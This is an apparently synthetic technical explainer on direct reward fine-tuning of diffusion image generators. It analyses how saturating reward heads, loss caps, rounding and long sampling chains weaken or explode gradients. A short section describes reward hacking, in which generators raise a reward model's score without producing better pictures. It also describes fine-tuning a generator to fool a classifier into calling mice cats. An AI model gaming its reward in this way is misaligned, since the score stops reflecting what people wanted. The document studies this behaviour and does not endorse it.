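# Saturating reward heads and vanishing gradients in direct reward fine-tuning of diffusion models

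## How is an image generator trained through a reward model's gradient?

Direct reward fine-tuning adjusts an image or video generator after its main training. A second network, the reward model, scores each output, and training backpropagates the gradient of that score through the generation process to update the generator's weights. Three research groups published versions between April and October 2023, and newer variants were still appearing in November 2026.

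An image generator's main training teaches it to imitate captioned pictures from the web, which leaves faults in its output. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists faults such as wrong object counts, wrong colours, and blurry or artefact-ridden images. Fine-tuning against a reward model's score is meant to correct such faults without requiring anyone to write down what a good picture is.

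### Sampling, scoring and the gradient

Most of these generators are diffusion models. During training, noise gradually corrupts a real image, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict the noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure random noise, x_T. At each of T steps, the denoiser estimates the noise in the current image x_t, given the text prompt c, and the sampler uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner image. The last step produces the finished image, x_0. The 2023 work usually used forty or fifty steps. Most of it used Stable Diffusion, an open generator that takes these steps in a compressed "latent" space, after which a decoder turns the result into pixels.

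With the common DDIM sampler, the only randomness is the starting noise x_T. Once x_T and the prompt c are fixed, the finished image is a differentiable function of the denoiser's weights θ. Flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX predict a velocity instead of the noise, but they also turn noise into an image through a chain of differentiable steps.

The scoring network, called a reward model, takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number. A large feature network extracts features from the input, and a reward head, the final operation, turns them into the score. The LAION aesthetic predictor puts a small network on top of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, and was trained on 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between two images, and their scores measure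 how well the image's features match the prompt's. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a different feature network, BLIP, with a small multi-layer head, and trained the model on 136,892 human comparisons.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, state the objective as the average score over prompts and starting noise:

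```
J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]
```

Here "sample" stands for the whole denoising chain and r for the reward model. Nothing in this formula keeps the generator close to the pretrained model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a common variant that subtracts a penalty for drifting away from that model.

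Training climbs J by gradient ascent. Write z for the output of the feature network and h for the head, so that r = h(z). The chain rule then splits the gradient for one image into three factors:

```
gradient of r  =  h′(z)  ×  ∂z/∂x_0  ×  ∂x_0/∂θ
```

The *head slope*, h′(z), is the amount the score moves when the head's input moves. The *feature sensitivity*, ∂z/∂x_0, is the amount that input moves when the pixels change. The *sampler sensitivity*, ∂x_0/∂θ, is the amount the pixels change when the generator's weights change; in a latent model it includes the decoder. (If z is a vector, the head slope is a vector too and the products are matrix products, but the argument is the same.)

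Because the factors multiply, one tiny factor shrinks the whole update. A head that squashes its output into a bounded range has flat regions where h′(z) is close to zero, which is called saturation. An image whose z falls in a flat region gives the generator almost no training signal, even if the other two factors are not small and a modest change to the image would change z a lot.

### The methods of 2023

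The early methods share the head slope and the feature sensitivity and differ in how much of the sampler sensitivity they compute. Clark and colleagues wrote several of them as a single algorithm, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
repeat:
    draw a prompt c and noise x_T
    choose a cut step k
    for t = T, ..., 1:
        if t = k:  x_t ← stop_gradient(x_t)
        guess ← (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t
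        if t = k and the method is ReFL:  x_0 ← guess; leave the loop
        x_{t−1} ← α_{t−1} · guess + σ_{t−1} · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)
    θ ← θ + η · (gradient of r(x_0, c) with respect to θ)
```

The denoiser is ε_θ, the fixed numbers α_t and σ_t give the shares of image and noise at step t, and η is the learning rate. The "guess" is the clean image that the denoiser's current estimate implies. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged, but the value is treated as a constant during differentiation, so no gradient reaches the steps before it.

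ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in April 2023, scores a prediction of the final image made from a partly denoised one, instead of the finished image itself. They had tracked the ImageReward scores of such predictions over 40 denoising steps and found that all of them were low up to step 15, but that after step 30 they separated good generations from bad ones. ReFL therefore denoises without gradients to a random step among the last ten, predicts the final image directly from there, and backpropagates through that one step.

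DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues in September, always finishes the image before scoring it. The plain version differentiates the entire chain (k = T), while DRaFT-K differentiates only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV differentiates only the last step, but adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times and sums the resulting gradients, which made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues introduced AlignProp in October 2023 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They found that full backpropagation made the generator produce the same image repeatedly within two epochs, so for each update they backpropagated through a random number of steps between 0 and 50.

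Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that backpropagating through fifty denoiser calls takes about a terabyte of memory. Two standard techniques reduce this. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices alongside them, which cuts the number of trained parameters from 800 million to about 800,000. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Checkpointing alone cut AlignProp's memory use from 512 gigabytes to 15.

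The groups disagreed about how many steps should carry the gradient. Xu and colleagues reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues found that the last step alone gave the best trade-off. With HPSv2 as the reward, their average score was 0.347 for one step and 0.303 for all fifty. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who reported HPSv2 on a different scale, got 3.30 with random truncation and 2.91 with one step. The groups used different learning rates, training lengths and regularisers, so these results do not establish which choice is best. They do show that the sampler sensitivity alone can limit training, even when the reward model is unchanged. Clark and colleagues attributed the problems with long chains to exploding gradients.

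### Training without the reward model's gradient

A policy gradient gets by without the head slope and the feature sensitivity altogether. DDPO, the best-known early example for diffusion models, comes from Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It treats each denoising step as a random action and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely:

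```
gradient of J = E[ Σ_t (gradient of log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)) · r(x_0, c) ]
```

Methods that use the reward only as a multiplier can take it from a formula, a file size or a person. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that direct methods, by contrast, cannot use rule-based or yes-or-no rewards, such as an object detector's output. A yes-or-no reward is the extreme case of a flat reward head, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

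Flat rewards also affect policy gradient methods, because if every image scores nearly the same, the scores carry little information about which actions to reinforce. But DDPO normalises its rewards, which magnifies the remaining differences, while a direct method has no such step unless someone adds one.

Training is slower without the reward model's gradient. In 2023 Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on 45 animal prompts. In that comparison DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, a result the DDPO team supplied after finding a bug in their original aesthetic reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a smaller gap with HPSv2: AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. The speedup depends on the reward and the implementation, and both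 comparisons are with DDPO, a policy-gradient method from 2023.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Direct methods are still used alongside policy gradients. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report of a family of image and video generators, divides reward fine-tuning into direct and policy-gradient methods. In May 2025, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with ReFL as a baseline and with a modified version of it. In November 2025, *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) extended ReFL to video, using a reward model that scores partly denoised latents and so does not need to decode every frame.

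Much of the 2026 work tries to send gradients to the early denoising steps, which fix an image's layout, without the high memory use or unstable gradients of a long chain. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates an image normally, then sends the gradient through a shortcut of two long steps between randomly chosen points. On FLUX, it beat both earlier direct methods and GRPO-type policy gradients, which adapt an algorithm from language-model training. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ReFL, DRaFT-LV and LeapAlign are all settings of one scheme, which runs the sampler without gradients, stores the result, and reruns only a few chosen steps with gradients on. The paper's three new settings improved results on most metrics across three generators, including FLUX.2-Klein.

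Another group of methods does not train the generator by backpropagating through the sampling chain. Adjoint Matching treats fine-tuning as a control problem and computes a target for each noisy state by working backwards from the reward gradient at the finished image. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches comparable or better results up to four times faster. The newest method, SERF (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, 2026), is simpler. It takes the reward gradient at the finished image, adds noise to that image, and trains the generator's velocity there towards the original model's velocity plus the reward gradient. The paper compares SERF with four methods, including DRaFT-LV, which was then three years old.

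SERF replaces the sampler sensitivity with an approximation that takes less compute, but it still multiplies the head slope by the feature sensitivity, as every method in this family does. In SERF, a flat head would also cause the loss to pull the generator back towards its starting point, because the training target is just the original model's velocity when the reward gradient is zero.

### Reward hacking and stalls

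A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a generator can raise its score without making better pictures, which is called reward hacking. The usual way to catch it is with a held-out evaluator, a human or model judge not used in training. In *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), the optimised reward kept rising during ReFL-type training after the score from HPSv3, a separate preference model, had begun to fall. Sorokin and colleagues saw ReFL add the same spots of light to one background after another while the score from HPSv2.1, the reward model used in training, kept rising.

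*Advantage Weighted Matching* argues that methods that follow the reward's gradient run a higher risk of reward hacking than methods that use only the reward's value. That is plausible, since the gradient points toward whatever raises the score, even if it exploits a flaw in the reward model. To guard against this, Liang and colleagues set the loss to zero for any image that scores above a threshold, so the image contributes no gradient.

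The same training method can also be used to attack a classifier deliberately. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The mice mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. Only the score in the training loop had changed, so any run of direct reward fine-tuning is also, in effect, a search for inputs that fool the reward model.

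A stall is a stretch of training in which the reward stops rising, whatever the cause. Training may have exhausted the reward model's easily exploited flaws, so that only better images would score higher, which is what the model's designer hopes for. Alternatively, the images may have drifted onto a flat part of the reward head, where the gradient has vanished and updates no longer move the generator towards images that exploit the remaining flaws. The reward curve looks the same in both cases.

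## Which reward heads saturate, and what happens to the gradient?

Whether a reward head saturates depends on its formula and the values it receives. Heads that output a probability flatten quickly. Several of the best-known image reward models instead output a cosine or an unbounded number. HPSv2 is the only one whose published scores allow a check, and its head stayed far from its flat region. Even when the head's formula gives a nonzero slope, the gradient can be zero because the training loss caps the reward or because the computer rounds the slope to zero.

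### Probabilities, log-probabilities and logits

A sigmoid converts an unbounded number z, called the logit, into a probability p between 0 and 1:

```
p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))        dp/dz = p(1 − p)
```

The slope is largest at p = 0.5. Far from that point, the slope shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit z moves further away, in either direction. A reward model with this head therefore gives little gradient for any image whose p is near 0 or 1.

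The same logit can supply two other scores. The log-probability, log p, has slope 1 − p, which is small only when p is close to 1. The raw logit has slope 1 everywhere.

| Logit z | Probability p | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.9933 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 1 |
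| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 |

Suppose that plain gradient ascent moves z at a speed equal to the head slope, with the feature and sampler sensitivities held constant. Climbing from z = 0 to z = 5 then takes 5 units of time on the raw logit and 158 on the probability. Climbing from z = 5 to z = 10 takes another 5 on the raw logit but about 21,900 on the probability. The sigmoid greatly slows the climb but never quite stops it. The log-probability makes the climb much faster when z is negative, taking 6 units of time to go from z = −5 to z = 0, compared with 158 for the probability.

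A plot of the probability p would also look flat between z = 5 and z = 10, even if the logit z kept rising at full speed, because p increases by less than 0.007 over that range.

Some image and video reward models have sigmoid heads. OpenDILab's *reward model* documentation describes one for images and videos with text, which passes its single score through a sigmoid, and recommends it for policy-gradient training. A vision-language model can also act as a reward model if the score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture is good. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the question "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt. RewardDance, a reward model for image and video generators, also uses a "yes" probability.

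That probability comes from a softmax over the model's whole vocabulary, but the slope formula carries over. Let u be the log-odds of "Yes" against all other tokens together:

```
u = z_yes − log( Σ_{other tokens j} e^(z_j) )        p_yes = σ(u)
```

The slope with respect to u is again p(1 − p). At u = 10, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 99.995%.

Saturation does not matter for ranking. Su and colleagues used the "yes" probability to decide which of two captions fitted an image, which requires only an ordering. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any monotone transformation of a reward model preserves its preference ranking. The probability, its logarithm and the logit therefore score identically on a test of human preferences, apart from ties caused by rounding, so such a test cannot reveal a saturated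 head.

A sigmoid head is also harmless if the logits stay small. For logits between −2 and 2, the slope never drops below 0.105, or 42% of its peak. Determining whether a particular run saturated therefore requires the logits of its images as well as the head's formula.

Direct reward fine-tuning can work when the reward is a probability. Clark and colleagues used the scores of an object detector, OWL-ViT, to train a generator to put more strawberries into bowls of fruit. OWL-ViT normally applies a sigmoid to its scores, so this reward probably had flat ends too, but the number of strawberries still grew during training. To generate mice with cat-like textures, they used the negative cross-entropy to the target class, which is a log-probability. Its slope is close to 1 at the start, when the classifier gives "cat" a probability near zero, and shrinks only as that probability rises. Diffusion-DRF,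 a newer method for video generators, also uses log-probabilities.

The clearest published derivation of the sigmoid problem comes from outside image generation. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model that generates text by denoising, much as an image generator does. Their reward was a program that marks a finished answer right or wrong, so it has zero slope almost everywhere. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the probability V of a right answer from a partly denoised state, and they sent the critic's gradient into the generator. The critic ends in a sigmoid, so maximising V multiplies every gradient by V(1 − V). They maximised the logit instead:

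```
gradient of logit(V) = (gradient of V) / ( V(1 − V) )
```

For any single sample, the two gradients differ only in length. Han and colleagues also report that going back to V lowered accuracy.

The gradient averaged over a batch does change direction, because the logit gives far more weight than the probability does to samples that the reward model scores confidently. Using the logit also changes the objective. Raising one image from z = 5 to z = 10 adds 5 to its logit but almost nothing to its probability, so a generator trained on logits is still rewarded for improving images that the reward model already rates as near-certain successes. This may be undesirable if the higher logits come from exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

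### A sigmoid in the reward model's training

Many reward models that output unbounded scores have a sigmoid in their training loss, which is easy to confuse with a sigmoid head. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard loss for comparisons:

```
loss = −log σ( r(preferred image) − r(other image) )
```

The sigmoid turns a difference of two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first image. It is dropped after the reward model is trained, so the generator receives the gradient of r itself. ImageReward's scores roughly follow a standard normal distribution; the four example images in Xu and colleagues' code repository score 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. *HPSv3*, a later preference model built on a vision-language model, has a head that outputs a mean and a spread, and the mean serves as an unbounded score.

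The sigmoid causes less trouble in a cross-entropy loss because the logarithm cancels most of its flatness. Han and colleagues train their critic with this loss on right-or-wrong labels R, and the slope with respect to the logit is V − R. When the critic is confident and wrong, the slope has a magnitude close to 1 and the critic learns quickly. But a generator that maximises V through the same sigmoid gets a slope close to zero when the critic confidently predicts failure.

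Using a bounded score in the Bradley–Terry loss causes the same problem when training the reward model itself. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on differences between its "yes" probabilities. It fitted human preferences about two percentage points worse than an ordinary scalar head, but kept more of the original model's ability to count objects and judge their positions. They attribute the gap to the constrained optimisation. Part of the constraint is that two probabilities differ by at most 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the trained model cannot assign more than a 73% chance to any human choice. Each gradient also carries a factor p(1 − p), where p is the "yes" probability.

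### The precedent from adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, had the same problem. A generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, will classify as real. The discriminator outputs the probability D that an image is real, and Goodfellow and colleagues first stated the generator's goal as minimising log(1 − D). With D = σ(z), the gradient of this loss with respect to z has magnitude D. Early in training, when the generator's images are poor and most need to improve, D is close to 0 and the gradient almost vanishes.

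They fixed this by maximising log D instead, which has slope 1 − D. At z = −5 this raises the slope from 0.0067 to 0.9933, a factor of about 150. The original loss became known as the saturating loss and the replacement as the non-saturating loss.

The remedy carries over only partly to direct reward fine-tuning. A discriminator keeps learning and classifies the generator's newest images as fake, so the flat region that matters most is where its output is near 0, and log D helps there. A reward model usually stays frozen while the generator improves, so its output for the generated images eventually approaches 1. There, the probability and its logarithm are both flat, and only the logit keeps its slope.

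Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou showed in 2017 that as the discriminator approaches perfection, its output becomes constant around the generated images, so the gradient with respect to the pixels vanishes along with the slope of the loss. The non-saturating loss divides by D, which is tiny there, and this magnifies any remaining errors. Under a simplified model of those errors, the updates have infinite variance. Replacing a reward head similarly fixes the head slope, one of the three factors of the reward gradient, but doesn't change the feature sensitivity. Han and colleagues faced a similar limit and took gradients only from the middle of the denoising process, partly because the first states are mostly noise and the predicted success barely varies there.

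### Cosine scores

HPSv2 has no sigmoid, but its score is bounded because it is the cosine of the angle between the image and prompt feature vectors. The scoring code scales both vectors to length one and takes their dot product. A score of 0.27 means an angle of about 74 degrees. HPSv2's predecessor, described in *Human Preference Score* (2023), multiplies the cosine by 100.

Write e for the image's vector before scaling, ê for the same vector at length one, w for the prompt's vector and θ for the angle between them. Then:

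```
r            =  w·e / ‖e‖  =  ‖w‖ cos θ
gradient     =  ( w − (w·ê) ê ) / ‖e‖
its length   =  ‖w‖ sin θ / ‖e‖
```

Making e longer does not change its cosine with w, so only the part of w perpendicular to e contributes to the gradient. That part has length ‖w‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the gradient vanishes when they line up. In HPSv2, w is the prompt's vector and has length one, so the perpendicular part has length sin θ, or √(1 − r²), where r is the cosine.

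With HPSv2 as the reward, Clark and colleagues raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2695 to 0.3536, the highest any of their variants reached. Over that range, the slope of the cosine, sin θ, falls from 0.96 to 0.94. The cosine would have to reach about 0.9996 to lose as much of its slope as a sigmoid loses between logits 0 and 5. Saturation of the head did not limit these runs. It also cannot explain why the variants with longer gradient chains scored lower, since those runs ended further from the flat region.

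‖e‖ can't be determined from the scores, and a larger ‖e‖ would also shrink the gradient. But HPSv2 is built on CLIP, which normalises its features just before the final projection, and this limits ‖e‖.

The same feature network could easily have had a saturated head. CLIP-type models multiply the cosine by a learned factor, capped at 100 in the original training, before a softmax turns it into a probability. A designer could have set that factor to 100 and rewarded each new image by the modelled probability that it would be preferred to an image from the original generator. The gain of 0.084 in cosine would then give a logit of 8.4, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.0002. That is less than 0.1% of the maximum slope, compared with 94% for the same images under the actual head.

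Constant factors such as that 100 can also make gradients from different reward models differ greatly in size without any saturation. When Clark and colleagues trained on three rewards at once, they weighted PickScore by 10, HPSv2 by 2 and the LAION aesthetic score by 0.05 because the gradients had very different sizes.

### The LAION aesthetic head

The second version of the LAION aesthetic predictor has a five-layer head, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025). In the code, those layers take 768 features to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. Only dropout separates them, which randomly zeroes some values during training and does nothing when the network scores an image. There are no activation functions, the nonlinear steps that normally separate a neural network's layers.

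Without them, the five layers collapse into one. Multiplying their matrices together gives a single vector w, and combining their offsets gives a single number b:

```
r = w·ê + b = ‖w‖ cos θ + b
```

The code first scales the CLIP features to length one, so ê appears here instead of e. Only this scaling bounds the score, which lies between b − ‖w‖ and b + ‖w‖; the code does not clip it to the 1-to-10 scale of the human ratings. The gradient has the same form as for HPSv2, ‖w‖ sin θ/‖e‖, and becomes small only when an image's features line up almost exactly with w.

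The linear head may help explain why all of Clark and colleagues' methods eventually produced very similar high-scoring images with the aesthetic reward. The aesthetic head does not use the prompt and pushes every image's features towards the same w, whereas HPSv2 has a different target vector for each prompt. Clark and colleagues added dropout to the aesthetic model to restore diversity, but the collapse persisted even at a dropout rate of 0.95. In a purely linear head, dropout makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average direction unchanged.

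One copy of this scorer, written for policy-gradient training, disables gradient computation because that kind of training doesn't need gradients from the scorer. A direct method that reused the file unchanged would get no reward gradient, whether or not the scorer's head was saturated. If the reward were the only term in the loss, the program would normally stop with an error, but with a second term it could keep running.

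### Caps in the training loss

ReFL does not maximise the reward model's score directly. Xu and colleagues pass the score through a function φ that converts it into a loss, and their algorithm leaves the choice of φ open. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives φ as a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since training minimises the loss, the ReLU has to act on something that falls as the reward rises, such as a − r for some ceiling a:

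```
loss = ReLU(a − r)        slope with respect to r:  −1 below a,  0 above a
```

The gradient is exactly zero for any image whose reward is above the ceiling a, even if the reward model's own head is linear. ImageReward scores roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so a ceiling of 0 would remove the gradient for about half of all images before training begins, and a ceiling of 2 for only about 2%. As scores rise during training, more images pass the ceiling and the average reward levels off near a, which is the expected result of this loss.

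*Hyper-SD* (2024) uses ReFL to improve a few-step generator, but its loss is simply −r, with no ceiling on the reward. Two runs that are both called ReFL can therefore behave quite differently at high rewards. LeapAlign uses a threshold that works like the ReLU, so images with rewards above it contribute no gradient.

Some losses instead penalise the distance |a − r| between the reward r and a target score a. The gradient changes sign at the target rather than vanishing, so images that score above a have their rewards pushed back down. The reward curve therefore levels off near a while the weights keep moving.

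AlignProp's code limits the aesthetic reward in another way, by stopping the run early to prevent overfitting, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The AlignProp trainer in TRL, a widely used fine-tuning library, accepts any user-supplied reward function, as Prabhudesai and colleagues' method requires, so we can't determine from the trainer alone whether the reward had a flat region.

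### Rounding to exactly zero

PyTorch and similar libraries compute a sigmoid's slope from its stored output p, as p(1 − p). If p has been rounded to 1, the computed slope is exactly 0, although in exact arithmetic it would never reach zero, and no later scaling can recover it.

The threshold depends on the number format. A value just below 1 rounds up to 1 when it is within half the gap between neighbouring numbers, which gives:

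| Format | p rounds to 1 when 1 − p is below | Logit at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁹ ≈ 0.002 | 6.2 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.00024 | 8.3 |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁵ ≈ 0.00000003 | 17.3 |

Rounding is much less of a problem on the failure side, because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. At z = −10, bfloat16 still stores p = 0.000045 to within half a percent, so the slope is small but usable. At z = 10, bfloat16 rounds p to 1, so the computed slope p(1 − p) is zero.

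Low-precision formats are common in direct reward fine-tuning. TRL's AlignProp trainer uses float16 mixed precision by default, though the user's reward function determines whether the sigmoid runs in that format. Clark and colleagues stored the pretrained generator's weights in bfloat16 and the trained LoRA weights in float32. That choice could not cause this failure with HPSv2, whose cosine head has no sigmoid.

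A softmax over "Yes" and "No" does slightly better because it still passes some gradient. When the "yes" probability rounds to 1, the standard formula returns zero for the "Yes" logit, but for the "No" logit it returns minus the "no" probability, which is small but doesn't round to zero.

Rounding can also make Han and colleagues' remedy fail. If the code computes V first and V rounds to 1, dividing by V(1 − V) gives zero divided by zero, so the logit has to come directly from the layer before the sigmoid. Rounding affects policy gradients too, because images whose scores all round to 1 are tied, and normalising the rewards can't separate them.

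### What the optimiser does with a small gradient

A small gradient does not always produce a small update, because most of these methods use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If every gradient were 100 times smaller from the first step to the last, Adam would take almost the same steps. This is consistent with an experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which DRaFT-1 performed nearly identically when they capped the gradient's length at values ranging from 0.001 to 1,000.

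Saturation is harder for Adam to correct than uniform shrinkage because it shrinks some gradients and not others. In a batch scored by a sigmoid, an image at logit 0 contributes 38 times as much gradient as an equally sensitive image at logit 5. If the loss also penalizes drift from the pretrained model, the penalty keeps its full gradient while the reward's gradient fades, so the update increasingly follows the penalty.

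Adam also adapts slowly to changes in gradient size. With its usual setting, its estimate of the squared gradient loses only a thousandth of its old value at each step. After a sudden 38-fold drop in the gradient, the estimate would take about 7,000 steps to adjust, and the updates would be too small until then. Clark and colleagues' smaller runs lasted only 2,000 steps. If the gradient dropped gradually, the updates would shrink less.

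Adam can't fully compensate for extreme saturation because it adds a small constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in TRL's AlignProp trainer). If a weight's gradient is 0.001 when the image is at logit 0, the gradient at logit 10 is still 18 times the constant, and Adam can magnify it. At logit 15, the gradient is about an eighth of the constant, so the update shrinks.

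### The heads compared

The slopes below are those of the score, or of the loss in the last row, with constant scaling factors left out.

| Head or loss | Size of the slope | Where it is flat | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid or "yes" probability p | p(1 − p) | Both ends | OpenDILab's scalar reward model; RewardDance; the "yes" score of Su and colleagues |
| Log-probability, log p | 1 − p | Success end only | The mouse-to-cat attack of Clark and colleagues; Diffusion-DRF |
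| Raw logit or unbounded score | 1 | Nowhere | ImageReward; *HPSv3*; the generator objective of Han and colleagues |
| Cosine | sin θ/‖e‖ | Only where the vectors almost line up | HPSv2; PickScore |
| Linear layers on normalised features | ‖w‖ sin θ/‖e‖ | Only near the highest and lowest possible scores | LAION aesthetic predictor |
| Capped loss, ReLU(a − r) | 1 below a, 0 above | Everywhere above a | ReFL as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes it; LeapAlign's threshold has the same effect |

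## What else can make the reward stop rising?

A saturated reward head is only one reason a reward curve can go flat. The gradient can also go wrong in the sampling chain, the optimiser can shrink the updates, a schedule or penalty can keep the weights from changing, or the generator may be unable to produce better images. Researchers have tested the sampling chain most thoroughly, and it has limited training even when the reward head was far from saturated.

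### Exploding gradients in long sampling chains

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write one step of a typical sampler, leaving out any fresh noise, as:

```
x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(x_t, t)
```

The sampler and its noise schedule fix the numbers a_t and b_t. To train the denoiser's call at an early step, backpropagation has to carry the reward gradient back through every later step, and each of those steps multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian:

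```
∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t = a_t · I + b_t · ∂ε_θ/∂x_t
```

Wang and colleagues note that the product of many such matrices can grow or shrink exponentially. Over fifty steps, a gradient that grows by 10% per step would end up about 117 times as long, and one that shrinks by 10% per step would keep about 0.5% of its original length.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the gradient grows. Clark and colleagues found that its norm, meaning its length, rises with K, the number of final denoising steps that carry the gradient. The HPSv2 score after 10,000 training steps fell once K passed 5:

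| K | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2695 |
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |

The K = 50 run improved 44% as much as the K = 1 run. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the longer-chain runs had levelled off or were still improving slowly.

The gradient also changes direction. Clark and colleagues found that for K above 30, it was nearly orthogonal to the one-step gradient. The K-step gradient is a sum that includes the last step's term, so an angle near 90 degrees suggests that the terms from earlier steps are together much larger. For example, if they were ten times as long as the last step's term and pointed in an unrelated direction, the angle would be 84 degrees.

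Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen cap and keeps its direction. With PickScore as the reward and K = 50, a cap of 0.001 improved training substantially, while a cap of 1,000 held it back. With K = 1, the cap made almost no difference. Clipping did not fully close the gap between long and short chains, perhaps because the direction of the gradients was also part of the problem.

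The full-chain gradient does worse than DRaFT-K's truncated one, even though *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the full-chain gradient as unbiased and the truncated one as biased. Even an exact gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the weights. If the sampler is very sensitive to its weights, the gradient may already be a poor guide after one update of ordinary size.

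### Stopping the gradient at the denoiser's input

Wu and colleagues' method, DRTune, removes the denoiser's Jacobian from the chain. It applies a stop-gradient, written sg, to the denoiser's input:

```
x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(sg(x_t), t)
```

The sampler still produces the same image, but each step now multiplies the gradient only by the known number a_t, so backpropagation can reach an early step without passing through the later denoiser calls. In the main comparison, DRTune trained five equally spaced steps out of fifty.

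Wu and colleagues found that without the stop-gradient, the gradient norm climbed rapidly from about K = 15 and full-chain DRaFT failed to optimise the reward. With it, the norm no longer exploded, full-chain DRaFT trained, and AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many iterations. The stop-gradient does not change the reward head, so a saturated head can't explain the difference.

Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ADT*, argue that DRTune's gradients still explode at early steps. With a DDIM sampler, a_t equals α_{t−1}/α_t, where α_t is the share of the clean image in the noisy state. Multiplying these ratios from step t to the finished image leaves 1/α_t, which is large when the state is almost pure noise. A second stop-gradient removes this factor:

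```
x_{t−1} = x_t + (a_t − 1) · sg(x_t) + b_t · ε_θ(sg(x_t), t)
```

Every step now passes the gradient back unchanged. When Shen and colleagues used DRTune's rule in their own method, ADT, instead, FID, a distance between generated and real images, worsened from 19.84 to 21.92, and the HPSv2 score fell from 27.59 to 27.40 (on a scale 100 times that of Clark and colleagues). This is weak evidence that DRTune stalls, because ADT trains against a discriminator that keeps learning, not a frozen reward model. The factor 1/α_t is also bounded at about 15 in Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, where α_t falls to about 0.068. In flow-matching models with the usual Euler sampler, a_t is 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

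*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gradient for one randomly chosen denoiser call per update. It starts from a parallel sampling scheme that expresses the finished image as the starting noise minus a sum over all the denoiser calls, which gives each call a direct path to the image. The method is much like DRTune with a single trained step. Its gradient norm stayed stable however early the chosen step was, while the norm from plain backpropagation exploded. In 1,000-step runs on 45 animal prompts, the method raised the aesthetic and HPSv2 scores faster than AlignProp with random truncation, in about half the running time.

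Dou and colleagues' code leaves the sampler's linear terms in the gradient, so with DDIM the 1/α_t factor should still be there. The gradient norm stayed stable anyway, so most of the explosion probably comes from the denoiser's Jacobians.

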